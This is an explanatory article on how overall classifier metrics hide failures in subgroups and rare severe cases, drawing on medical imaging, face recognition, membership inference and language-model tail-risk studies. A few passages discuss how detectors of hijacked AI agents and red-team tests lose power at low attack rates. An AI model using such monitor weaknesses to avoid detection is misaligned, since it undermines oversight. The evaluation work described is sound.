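Filter A's overall recall is 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.936. A group with 5 per cent of the positives can lower overall recall by at most 5 percentage points, even if the classifier misses every case in it. The effect on accuracy is smaller, because the 50 rare requests are 0.5 per cent of the 10,000 test items.

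The same equation shows what an overall recall can guarantee. If a group has a share s of the positives, the lowest recall it can have is

(overall recall − (1 − s)) / s

or zero if that is negative. An overall recall of 0.936 therefore guarantees nothing about a group with 5 per cent of the positives. To be sure that recall in such a group is at least 0.5, an evaluator would need an overall recall of 0.975. For a group with 1 per cent of the positives, the figure is 0.995.

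Filter A's lead also depends on the mix of requests. If the rare kind makes up a share s of harmful requests, overall recall is 0.98 − 0.88s for filter A and 0.92 − 0.02s for filter B. These are equal when s is about 7 per cent, so a rise in the rare kind from 5 to 8 per cent of harmful requests would put filter B ahead on overall recall even if neither filter changed.

### The AUC averages over pairs of groups

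The AUC compares positives with negatives, so its weights depend on both. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, write it as a sum over every pairing of a group of positives with a group of negatives:

AUC = Σ Σ (share of positives in group i) × (share of negatives in group j) × AUC(i, j)

Here AUC(i, j) is the chance that a random positive from group i scores above a random negative from group j. If the negatives form one shared group, as harmless requests do for filter A, the weights depend only on each group's share of the positives. Suppose a filter separates the common kind from harmless requests with an AUC of 0.995 and the rare kind with an AUC of 0.60. The pooled AUC is 0.95 × 0.995 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.975, which is high even though the filter ranks the rare kind only slightly better than chance.

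When each group has its own negatives, the pooled AUC can be high even if the classifier fails in every group. Suppose a company runs two forums. One has 90 per cent of the harmful posts and 10 per cent of the harmless ones, and the other has the rest. A filter scores posts only by forum, giving 0.9 to every post on the first and 0.1 to every post on the second. Its AUC is 0.5 within each forum, because every pair of a harmful and a harmless post is tied. When the forums are pooled, 81 per cent of these pairs combine a harmful post from the first forum with a harmless one from the second, and the filter orders them correctly. Another 18 per cent are ties, which count half, so the pooled AUC is 0.90.

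Evaluators can also go wrong by checking the AUC only within each group, which ignores pairs of people from different groups. Kallus and Zhou call the AUC for these pairs the xAUC. They trained a logistic regression on data about 6,167 people from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. In their model, a higher score meant a person was less likely to reoffend. The AUC was 0.737 among Black people and 0.701 among white people, which suggests that the model was slightly more accurate for Black people.

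Comparisons across groups gave very different results. A white person who did not reoffend scored above a Black person who committed a violent offence in 81.3 per cent of pairs. With the races reversed, the figure was 60.4 per cent. If a court or a social service used the ranking to decide whom to trust or help, Black people who didn't reoffend would often rank below white people who did. In data on heart disease, the same kind of model had an AUC of 0.768 for both sexes, but women who developed the disease outranked men who did not in 73.7 per cent of pairs. With the sexes reversed, the figure was 79.5 per cent.

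An xAUC gap alone doesn't prove that the scores are wrong. Kallus and Zhou report that the COMPAS model was well calibrated within each race. If one group has a higher rate of reoffending in the data, calibrated scores will tend to be less favourable for everyone in that group, including those who don't reoffend. The gap shows which group the ranking errors disadvantage more, and whether that is acceptable depends on how people use the ranking.

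### When every group improves and the total gets worse

Overall recall depends on the mix of cases, so a worse filter can score higher than a better one when the two are tested on different sets. Suppose filter A's developers improve it and test the new version on 1,000 new harmful requests, 200 of them of the rare kind.

| | Original filter A | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Common kind | 931 of 950 (0.98) | 792 of 800 (0.99) |
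| Rare kind | 5 of 50 (0.10) | 80 of 200 (0.40) |
| All harmful requests | 936 of 1,000 (0.936) | 872 of 1,000 (0.872) |

The improved version has higher recall on both kinds of request but lower recall overall, because the new test set contains four times as many difficult requests. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It cannot occur in recall when two filters are tested on the same requests, because each group's share is then the same for both filters.

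Weighting both sets of group results by the same mix corrects this. With the original mix of 95 and 5 per cent, the improved version has a recall of 0.9605, compared with 0.936 for the original. This requires results for each kind of request, so an evaluator who kept only the two totals would probably reject the better filter.

### Hidden subgroups in medical images

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) gave an early demonstration of this problem in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. They examined three collections of X-rays for what they call hidden stratification, in which a data set's labels don't distinguish between subgroups. For example, the label "lung cancer" covers several kinds of tumour that look different and carry different risks.

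The most serious case was pneumothorax, in which air collects between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a tube called a chest drain. The researchers used an existing neural network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewing the cases it missed noticed that many were pneumothorax cases without a drain, so the team labelled every pneumothorax in the test set by whether it had one.

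| Pneumothorax cases | AUC | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | not given |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 | 0.60 |

A drain, which shows that a patient has been treated, was present in 80 per cent of the pneumothorax cases. Drains are easy to see, and the network appears to have relied on them. It was therefore better at finding patients who had already been treated than untreated ones, whose lives may be in danger.

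The figures aren't fully consistent. If both groups share the same negatives, AUCs of 0.94 and 0.77 with shares of 80 and 20 per cent should give an overall AUC of 0.906, not 0.87, so the results may come from slightly different sets of cases. Part of the gap in precision may come from prevalence, since cases with a drain were four times as common. But neither point explains the difference of 0.17 in AUC between the two groups.

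The gaps in the other two collections had different causes. A network that detected hip fractures had an overall AUC of 0.994 and recall of 0.981, but recall was only 0.900 for subtle fractures, which made up 6 per cent of the cases, and 0.911 for fractures of the cervical type, which made up 13 per cent. In a collection of limb X-rays labelled only as normal or abnormal, the AUC was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for images that showed hardware such as surgical implants, and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Although this last gap is large, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues consider it unlikely to harm patients, because degenerative disease is rarely urgent or unexpected.

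These networks are old, so their exact results are weak evidence about products on sale today. But the mechanism could recur in any classifier whose training data contain a convenient clue that is missing from the cases that matter. Homeyer, Geißler and colleagues (2022) later drew on this work in *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology*, where they ask developers of software that reads tissue images to define the relevant subsets, such as disease variants, patient groups and scanner types, before collecting any test data.

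### What face-analysis tests found

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. They collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and labelled each person's sex and skin type. The table gives the percentage of people each program misclassified in 2017.

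| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Reporting results separately by sex and by skin type would have understated how often IBM's program failed on darker-skinned women. It misclassified 34.7 per cent of them, compared with 20.3 per cent of all women and 22.4 per cent of all darker-skinned people.

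A different test set could have hidden most of this. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3 per cent of the parliamentarians but only 4.4 per cent of an existing US government benchmark, in which 59.4 per cent were lighter-skinned men. If the test set had matched the benchmark's proportions and each group's error rate had stayed the same, IBM's overall error would have been about 5.1 per cent instead of 12.1.

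Those products date from 2017, and later tests have mostly examined a different task, face recognition. In this task, a program judges whether two photographs show the same person, and a false positive is a match between two different people. NIST, the US standards institute, runs a continuing public test of these programs. When it announced its 2019 results, NIST said that differences between demographic groups were much larger for false positives than for false negatives. These differences appeared in many but not all of the programs, and NIST expected the most accurate ones to have smaller differences.

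NIST's *FRTE Demographics* (tables dated March 2025) explains how the institute now measures gaps between demographic groups. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that the overall false-positive rate is 0.00003, then finds the highest and lowest rates among groups defined by five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. Because every algorithm has the same overall rate by design, only the group rates can show a difference.

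An overall error rate can hide very large gaps between subgroups. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a set of NIST slides, gives results for searches of a whole database, with thresholds set so that 1 in 500 searches overall would return a wrong match. In one chart, the wrong-match rate was 1 in 16 for East Asian women and about 1 in 1,300 for East European men. These are extremes selected from a chart of many algorithms, not typical values.

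The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tests the Cognitec software that British police use to search a national database of custody photographs. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 images. With no threshold on the match score, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches for someone who was in those images.

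Results by group depended on the threshold. At 0.8, the software found 99.0 per cent of true matches, but it returned a wrong person in 2.7 per cent of searches for someone who wasn't in the database. At 0.9, it returned no wrong matches but missed more true ones.

| Group | Wrong matches at 0.8 | True matches found at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.7% | 91.9% |
| White | 0.04% | 91.3% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 97.9% |
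| Black | 5.5% | 86.9% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 83.0% |

Black women made up 15 per cent of the volunteers but accounted for roughly half of the wrong matches at the lower threshold, far more than any other group. At the higher threshold, the software missed Black men most often. The average for Black people hides both results, so splitting the data once may not be enough. The group that fares worst can also change with the threshold and the type of error.

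The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of this test says that the software finds a true match in over 99 per cent of searches at the setting the police use. It acknowledges that some groups are more likely to appear wrongly in the results "in a limited set of circumstances". Trained officers check every possible match, and the department has bought a replacement algorithm made by Idemia. A second Home Office summary says that the new algorithm has accurate settings with no significant demographic variation.

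Human checks reduce the harm from false matches but don't eliminate it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to mistaken face matches, as of March 2026. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports progress in software that estimates people's ages, with average errors and demographic gaps both shrinking in the newest programs.

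### Are the cases harder?

A classifier can do worse on a subgroup because that group's cases are harder, and a developer may argue that the classifier is therefore not at fault. NIST notes that poor lighting, or a camera at the wrong height for a very tall or short person, can make a program miss true matches. But people in the group still receive worse results, so the cause matters more for choosing a remedy than for judging the size of the problem.

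Comparing groups on images of similar quality helps show whether image quality explains a gap in error rates. The photographs from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting than the others, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated their analysis on the 437 South African parliamentarians, whose photographs were consistent and included many people of each skin type. Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8 per cent of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. There were only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so their true error rate could be as high as 11 per cent, but that is still less than half the rate for darker-skinned women. Image quality therefore doesn't account for the whole gap. Buolamwini and Gebru add that skin colour itself may not be the cause either, since it may go along with face shapes or styles of dress and grooming that were rare in the training data.

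A second check is whether another classifier, or a human expert, can handle the same cases. Filter B catches 45 of the 50 rare requests, so it is possible to recognize them. Filter A's developers could still argue that filter B just makes a different trade-off, since it catches fewer common requests. They could test this by lowering filter A's threshold until it catches the rare kind and counting the extra false alarms.

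The results for Face++ suggest that a threshold can be part of the cause of a subgroup's errors. The program misclassified 21.3 per cent of women but only 0.7 per cent of men, as one would expect if its threshold favoured "male". Users couldn't investigate this because the program gave a label but no score.

### Are the labels wrong?

Wrong labels can make a good classifier look bad. Filter A let 45 of the 50 rare requests pass, and if some of those 45 are harmless, it was right to do so. An evaluator can calculate how many labels would have to be wrong to explain a low score. Even if 20 of the 45 were harmless, filter A would have caught only 5 of the remaining 30 rare requests. For its recall on the rare kind to reach 0.5, 40 of the 45 labels would have to be wrong. Several reviewers who don't know what either filter decided could check all 45 in an afternoon.

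Label errors are a more serious problem in large collections. In the limb X-rays, only 60 per cent of the cases in which a radiologist found degenerative joint disease were labelled "abnormal". Some of the network's apparent mistakes may therefore be mistakes in the labels. But the network was also trained on labels like these, so it learned to treat many diseased joints as normal. Correcting the test labels is only the first step, because it doesn't fix any errors the network learned in training.

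In face recognition, a database may hold one person under two names, and a correct match then counts as a false positive. Grother lists such errors, along with twins and siblings, among the causes of high scores between photographs labelled as different people. The National Physical Laboratory examined 28 photographs with odd results, partly to look for wrong labels, and left a pair of identical twins out of its count of wrong matches. For tissue images, Homeyer and colleagues recommend having several observers at different hospitals label the images and recording any disagreement that remains.

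### Is the sample too small?

Confidence intervals show how uncertain the results from a small group are. Filter A caught 5 of 50 rare requests, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for its recall runs from 0.04 to 0.21. Filter B's runs from 0.79 to 0.96, so chance does not plausibly explain the difference. If the test had included only five rare requests and filter A had missed them all, its interval would have run from 0 to 0.43. An evaluator could then say that recall was probably poor but could not estimate it precisely.

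The solution is to collect more cases from the group. An evaluator needs about 140 rare requests to measure a recall of about 0.90 to within 5 percentage points. Only 0.5 per cent of all requests are of the rare kind, so a random sample would need about 28,000 requests to include that many. It takes much less work to collect the rare kind deliberately and then use its true share of all requests when calculating the overall figures. Homeyer and colleagues also advise choosing the sample size in advance, based on how wide an interval the evaluator can accept.

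The precision of an error rate can depend more on the number of people tested than on the number of tests. The National Physical Laboratory ran 3,914 searches for people who were not in the database, but used photographs of only 401 volunteers, and someone who resembles a person in the database may produce a wrong match with every photograph. The laboratory gives a standard error of 0.5 percentage points for its overall wrong-match rate of 2.7 per cent, about twice what 3,914 independent searches would give. The difference in rates between Black women and Black men would still be very unlikely to arise by chance, with a p-value below 0.001.

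Checking many groups creates the opposite risk, that a group will look weak by chance. If a filter has a true recall of 0.94 in each of twenty groups, and the test includes 50 requests from each, the lowest measured recall will typically be about 0.88. An evaluator who finds a weak group after searching through many should test it again on fresh data before drawing conclusions.

A lack of statistical significance is not evidence that the groups are equal. The National Physical Laboratory counts a system as equitable if the variation between groups is not statistically significant. By that rule, a system can pass simply because the study had too little data to detect a difference. At a threshold of 0.85, the Cognitec software's rate of wrong matches was 1.2 per cent for Black women and 0.2 per cent overall, a gap the laboratory considered too small to assess as significant with this sample.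 The same caution applies to the statement that the replacement has settings with "no significant demographic variation". A confidence interval for the gap would be more useful because it would show how large a difference the test could have missed.

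## Why do overall scores say little about rare and severe errors?

The prescription forgeries that filter A mostly missed made up 5 per cent of its harmful test items. Tail errors can be much harder to find than these, and each of the three kinds needs a different method. Evaluators have to measure at a strict threshold to find errors that appear only at very low false-positive rates, choose test items differently to find errors on rare inputs, and grade errors by severity to identify the disastrous ones.

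### Very low false-positive rates

Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million harmless requests a day. Filter A, with its false-positive rate of 0.02, would wrongly flag 200,000 of them. A team that can review only 1,000 false alarms a day needs a rate of at most 0.0001.

The AUC hardly reflects performance at such low false-positive rates. On the ROC curve, false-positive rates from 0 to 0.001 form a strip that is 0.001 wide and at most 1 high, so they add at most 0.001 to the area. Suppose two filters have the same curve above a false-positive rate of 0.001, but below it one catches 90 per cent of harmful requests and the other catches none. Their AUCs would differ by only 0.0009, for example 0.9800 and 0.9791.

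*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) makes this argument about privacy attacks that try to tell whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Such an attack is a classifier whose positives are the training records. The paper compares two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1 per cent of people with certainty and guesses about everyone else, while the other is right 50.05 per cent of the time for everybody. Both have an accuracy of 50.05 per cent, but only the first reliably exposes anyone. The first attack's AUC is also close to the 0.50 expected from guessing. The paper puts it at about 0.51, and the arithmetic gives a figure even closer to 0.50.

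They found the same problem in a real attack. Its accuracy was 60 per cent on equal numbers of members and non-members, but at a false-positive rate of 0.001 it identified no members. Of the 1 per cent of records it rated most likely to be members, only 48 per cent were members. The attack was good at recognizing non-members, which is of little use to someone trying to expose members.

Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting recall at a fixed low false-positive rate, such as 0.001 or 0.00001, along with the whole ROC curve on logarithmic axes, which stretch out the low rates. Rezaei and Liu (2020), in *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*, had already complained that published attacks looked successful because researchers left out the attacks' high false-positive rates. *Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy* (2023) illustrates later practice by using logarithmic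 axes in its plots and comparing attacks at a false-positive rate of 0.01.

A privacy attacker may be satisfied with a recall of 1 per cent if the few identifications are reliable. The operator of a safety filter would consider that recall a failure, but would also need to measure recall to detect the failure.

The partial AUC is an alternative for operators who know only the range of false-positive rates they can accept. It is the area under the ROC curve up to a limit β:

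Partial AUC = ∫ recall(x) dx, from x = 0 to x = β

where x is the false-positive rate. A perfect classifier gets β and a random one gets β²/2. A standard rescaling, which *Restricting datasets to classifiable samples augments discovery of immune disease biomarkers* sets out, makes the result easier to read:

Standardized partial AUC = ½ × [1 + (partial AUC − β²/2) / (β − β²/2)]

This version is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for an uninformative one, whatever the range, according to *pROC*, a paper on a program for analysing ROC curves. With β = 0.001, the two filters with nearly equal AUCs score 0.95 and 0.50.

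The partial AUC is still an average, so over false-positive rates from 0 to 0.001 it mostly reflects rates above 0.0001, which make up nine-tenths of the range. It can also include thresholds where recall is too low to be useful, so *Two-Way Partial AUC and Its Properties* (2015) sets a minimum recall as well as a maximum false-positive rate. Using a range of false-positive rates instead of a single rate can change the conclusion. *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* describes a comparison of two ROC curves for CT scans, read with and without the patient's history. The difference was significant at a false-positive rate of 10 per cent but not over the range from 0 to 10 per cent. When the required rate is known, recall at that rate is therefore a better measure.

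Measuring a low false-positive rate takes many negatives. Filter A's test set has 9,000 harmless requests, so a rate of 0.001 corresponds to nine false positives, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.0005 to 0.0019. A rate of 0.0001 corresponds to less than one false positive, so this test set is too small to measure it.

The false positive rate may also change when the inputs do. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used a detector of machine-written text whose threshold gave 1 per cent false positives on benchmark texts. On control web pages, the rate was 4.5 per cent for English pages and 28.5 per cent for bilingual pages. Both figures are somewhat too high because any machine-written text among the control pages counted as a false positive, but that is unlikely to explain the large gap between them.

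### When almost everything is harmless

Low false-positive rates matter most when positives are rare. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter has a recall of 95 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. In a million requests, the filter catches 95 of the 100 harmful ones but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. So 95 of its 10,094 flags are correct, a precision of about 0.94 per cent. For half the flags to be correct at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095 per cent.

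The general formula is

Precision = prevalence × recall / [prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate]

People who judge a flag by the classifier's recall and ignore prevalence commit the base-rate fallacy. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) notes that summaries of the ROC curve do not depend on prevalence, so a high AUC does not rule out low precision.

Prevalence can also reverse a ranking. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares a single detector of AI-generated images with an ensemble of several detectors. If 1 per cent of images are AI-generated, precision is 0.565 for the single detector and 0.128 for the ensemble, because the ensemble has 9.4 times as many false positives per genuine image.

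Precision also depends on which negatives are in the test set. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tests detectors of AI agents that an attacker has taken over. One detector has an AUC of 0.879. At a threshold meant to catch 80 per cent of attacks, however, its precision is 0.076 when 2 per cent of sessions are attacks and 0.004 when 0.1 per cent are. At the 2 per cent rate, precision rises to 0.117 if all the negatives are ordinary sessions and falls to 0.039 if they are all harmless sessions that are hard to tell from attacks.

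Evaluators seldom know exactly how common attacks are in use, so *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) advises reporting precision over a range of plausible attack rates. In its example, a defence that stops 90 per cent of attacks and wrongly stops 1 per cent of harmless interactions has a precision of 47.6 per cent when 1 interaction in 100 is an attack. If attacks are ten times rarer, the defence needs a false-positive rate ten times lower to keep nearly the same precision. The paper also suggests checking only important decisions, such as large money transfers, where attacks make up a larger share of cases.

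A filter with low precision can still be useful. The filter with a precision of 0.0094 flags about 10,000 of a million requests, including 95 of the 100 harmful ones. If a second filter with the same error rates checked the flagged requests and made its mistakes independently, it would flag about 90 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones, for a precision of 0.47. But two filters trained on similar data probably make many of the same mistakes, so the gain in precision would be smaller.

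### What a test without failures shows

If the true miss rate is m and the test items are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in n items is (1 − m)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 0.05:

Upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives this limit for small medical trials. When the sample size n is more than about 30, the limit is close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

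| Items without a miss | Upper limit for the true miss rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| about 30,000 | 0.01% |

A filter that catches all 50 test requests of a rare kind could still miss nearly 6 per cent of such requests overall. Small tests are also likely to find no failures even when some exist. If the true failure rate is 0.1 per cent, a test with 313 independent items has a 73 per cent chance of finding none.

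Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test that finds no failures should change someone's mind. Suppose the failure rate is either 0.1 or 0.05 per cent. If a test of 520 items finds no failures, the odds in favour of the higher rate should be multiplied by 0.77, a small change. One failure would multiply them by 1.54. If the two possible rates are instead 1 and 0.5 per cent, finding no failures is much stronger evidence and multiplies the odds by about 0.07. Even one failure then favours the lower rate, because the higher rate would produce about five on average. A test of this size can therefore support a claim about common failures but provides very little evidence about rare ones.

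These calculations assume that the items are independent. If 3,000 test requests are rewordings of 30 originals, and the filter always treats rewordings of the same original alike, the test contains only 30 independent items and the upper limit is 9.5 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. The calculations also assume that the test detects the failures that occur. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells medical reviewers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm in a trial before interpreting a count of zero. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns that statistical guarantees about AI agents rest on assumptions that audits do not test.

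Testing alone is impractical for confirming very low failure rates. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that supporting a claim of one failure in a billion runs takes about three billion runs without a failure. For ordinary software, a mathematical proof can rule out failure on most inputs. If the proof covered all but 0.1 per cent of uses, about three million failure-free runs on the remaining uses would be enough to support the same claim. Such proofs are rarely available for large neural networks.

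Rare failures still occur when a system has many users. If a failure has a probability of one in a million per use, the chance of at least one in a million independent uses is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 = 0.63

A classifier that fails on average once per million uses has a 63 per cent chance of failing at least once in a million uses, because some runs of that length have several failures and others have none. Over three million uses, the chance is 95 per cent.

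### Estimating failures that the test set is too small to contain

An evaluator who already knows where failures may be can use targeted sampling, which means deliberately collecting examples of those cases, as recommended above for small subgroups. If a filter misses 30 of 100 harmful requests collected in a language that makes up 1 in 10,000 harmful requests, that language adds about 0.0001 × 0.30 = 0.00003 to the overall miss rate. But targeted sampling cannot estimate kinds of failure that nobody thought to collect.

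Importance sampling draws cases from an altered distribution in which failures are more common, then corrects for the alteration. Each failure counts as

weight = probability under real conditions / probability under altered conditions

Suppose one kind of harmful output has a probability of 0.0001 in a language model and 0.1 in an altered version. Among 1,000 outputs from the altered version, about 100 are harmful, and each has a weight of 0.001. The estimated probability for the original model is 100 × 0.001/1,000 = 0.0001, which matches the true value.

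Suppose the real model also produces a second kind of harmful output with a probability of 0.0001, and the altered version almost never does. The estimate will usually still be 0.0001, half the true rate, and repeated runs will give similar estimates. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage. When an output of the second kind does appear, its weight is so large that the estimate may be far too high.

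*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to estimate how often language models give harmful answers to a given query. One model's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful queries, but when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per query, at least one was harmful for 74 per cent of the queries. Importance sampling matched the estimates from this brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

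The method requires access to the model's internal weights and relies on another model to judge which answers are harmful. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes, and these mistakes matter more when harmful answers are rare. A judge that wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless answers would flag about ten in 10,000, so nearly every query would appear to have a harmful answer. The check against brute force also excludes queries for which brute force found no harmful answer, yet the paper reports some probabilities as low as 5 in a trillion, which 10,000 samples cannot confirm.

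A newer method, described in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026), avoids the altered model by taking all its text from the real one. It stops at intervals to copy the partial outputs that seem likely to become harmful and drop some of the others, and it adjusts the weights of the partial outputs so that the estimate is correct on average. In a test where the harmful output had a probability of about 0.000012, the best version was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling, but the spread of its estimates was still larger than the probability itself. The reference value came from about a million ordinary samples, which would have included only 13 harmful outputs. That makes the reference value uncertain by roughly 28 per cent, too much to distinguish between methods with reported errors of 1 and 10 per cent.

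Their method has a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes. In another test, they widened the definition after sampling and reused the old samples. Their estimates were within 15 per cent of the reference, while those from two methods that sample from altered distributions, including the one from Angell and colleagues, were about 60 per cent too low.

Estimates can also be too low or too high, depending on the method. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) tried to estimate probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ in small models. Some methods often found no failures and returned zero, while another tended to overestimate. The best method depended on how heavily the researchers penalized underestimates, so they proposed a proper scoring rule with an adjustable penalty. Someone checking for catastrophic failures might prefer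 the method that overestimates.

Extreme-value extrapolation uses the riskiest cases in a small test to predict the riskiest cases in a much larger number of uses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate for each test query the probability p that the model's response shows some unwanted behaviour. They convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and assume that among the riskiest queries

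log(1/n) = a × ψ + b

where 1/n is the share of queries with a score of at least ψ. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores and extend the line to larger n.

Suppose the riskiest 1 per cent of queries have probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest 0.1 per cent at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The line implies that it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, to 2.67 at 10,000 queries and 1.78 at 100,000. The forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 queries is 10^−1.78, or about 0.017.

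Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72 per cent of their forecasts for the riskiest query were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been much further off. The method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

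The forecasts assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. An attacker who changes tactics or a new group of users would break that assumption. Fitting the line to only ten values also makes it sensitive to which queries were in the test. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful text, although the researchers also got good results in a smaller experiment that accepted any answer with a certain keyword. They could not check forecasts for billions of queries.

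Angell and colleagues also forecast the risk from unseen queries, with good results. But they split 25 rewordings of each of 309 queries at random into test and deployment sets, so the "unseen" queries were mostly rewordings of queries already in the test set. Forecasting the risk from such queries is easier than forecasting the risk from new topics.

These studies forecast a language model's output, which varies from one attempt to the next. Many filters always return the same result for the same request, so running them again adds no information. An evaluator could instead extrapolate from how far each harmful request scores above the threshold, but would have to test separately whether those scores follow a predictable pattern.

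### Errors of unequal severity

An error count gives a wrong date the same weight as an invented court ruling. Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, graded the answers of 21 language models to 10,000 questions on a severity scale from 0 to 4, then measured how quickly each model's errors become rarer as severity increases. In 85 of the 210 pairs of models, the two had similar error rates (within 5 percentage points) but clearly different severity patterns. That gap is wide for accurate models, and this is a single researcher's preprint, but the result suggests that a model's error rate doesn't reliably indicate how severe its errors are.

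A severity scale records how serious errors are, which an error count leaves out, but it normally only ranks them. Reviewers may agree that a severe error is worse than a moderate one without knowing how many times worse. Suppose they grade filter A's 64 misses as 60 mild and 4 severe, and filter B's 81 misses as 80 mild and 1 severe.

| Way of combining the misses | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
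| Count every miss as 1 | 64 | 81 |
| Mild 1, moderate 2, severe 3 | 72 | 83 |
| Mild 1, moderate 8, severe 24 | 156 | 104 |
| Take the worst miss | Severe | Severe |

Filter A is better with equal steps, but steep steps make filter B better. The ranking changes when a severe miss counts as much as 6.67 mild ones, so the choice again depends on how heavily each kind of error is weighted.

Researchers have used all three kinds of severity rule. *Equal CER, Unequal Damage* (2026) grades text recognition mistakes and treats the steps of its scale as equally spaced. The medical benchmark in *First, do NOHARM* (2025) uses weights of 1, 8 and 24, which its developers chose because they gave stable rankings. Stable rankings are useful, but they do not show that a severe medical error is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

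*Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) takes the highest severity in each response because severity is "ordinal, not additive", and separately counts the kinds of risk present. Taking the maximum avoids assumptions about how far apart the severity levels are. But if an evaluator applied it to a whole test set, as in the last row of the table, one severe miss would score the same as a hundred, and larger test sets would tend to get worse scores. Averaging over only the worst cases is a compromise between the maximum and the overall mean.

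Severity scales also depend on consistent grading. The same medical study gives its judge examples for each kind of risk, such as "stop your insulin" for the highest level and advice to try a saline rinse for the lowest. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians used a World Health Organization scale from no harm to death, and the researchers measured how often two clinicians agreed. These grades describe the harm an error could do, which may differ from the harm it actually does.

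Severe errors are usually few, so a severity-weighted score can be less certain than a plain count of errors. With weights of 1, 8 and 24, filter A's 4 severe misses account for 96 of its 156 points. The difference between 4 severe misses and 1 could easily be due to chance.

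## How are failing subgroups found when nobody has labelled them?

Filter A's failure on prescription forgeries was easy to measure because the 50 requests had their own label. Without that label, an evaluator has only 1,000 requests marked "harmful" and a list of 64 misses. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, who reported the chest-drain failure, describe three ways to look for hidden groups: schema completion, error auditing and algorithmic measurement.

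In schema completion, experts write a fuller list of subclasses before the test and label the test items by subclass. For filter A, "harmful" might be divided into subclasses such as harassment, fraud and prescription forgery. Only the test set needs the extra labels, and a professional body could agree on the list and expect every developer to report results for it. But the method finds only failures in subclasses that someone thought to list, and the list goes out of date when new diseases, treatments or kinds of request appear.

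In error auditing, a person reads the classifier's mistakes and looks for a pattern, as the radiologist who noticed the missing drains did. This can reveal groups that nobody expected. Of filter A's 64 misses, 45 concern prescriptions, so a reader would probably notice them quickly. If a kind of request had only three examples in the test and filter A missed all three, the reader could easily overlook them. The reader must also check how common each kind is among the requests the filter caught, because a kind that makes up half of all requests will normally make up about half of the misses.

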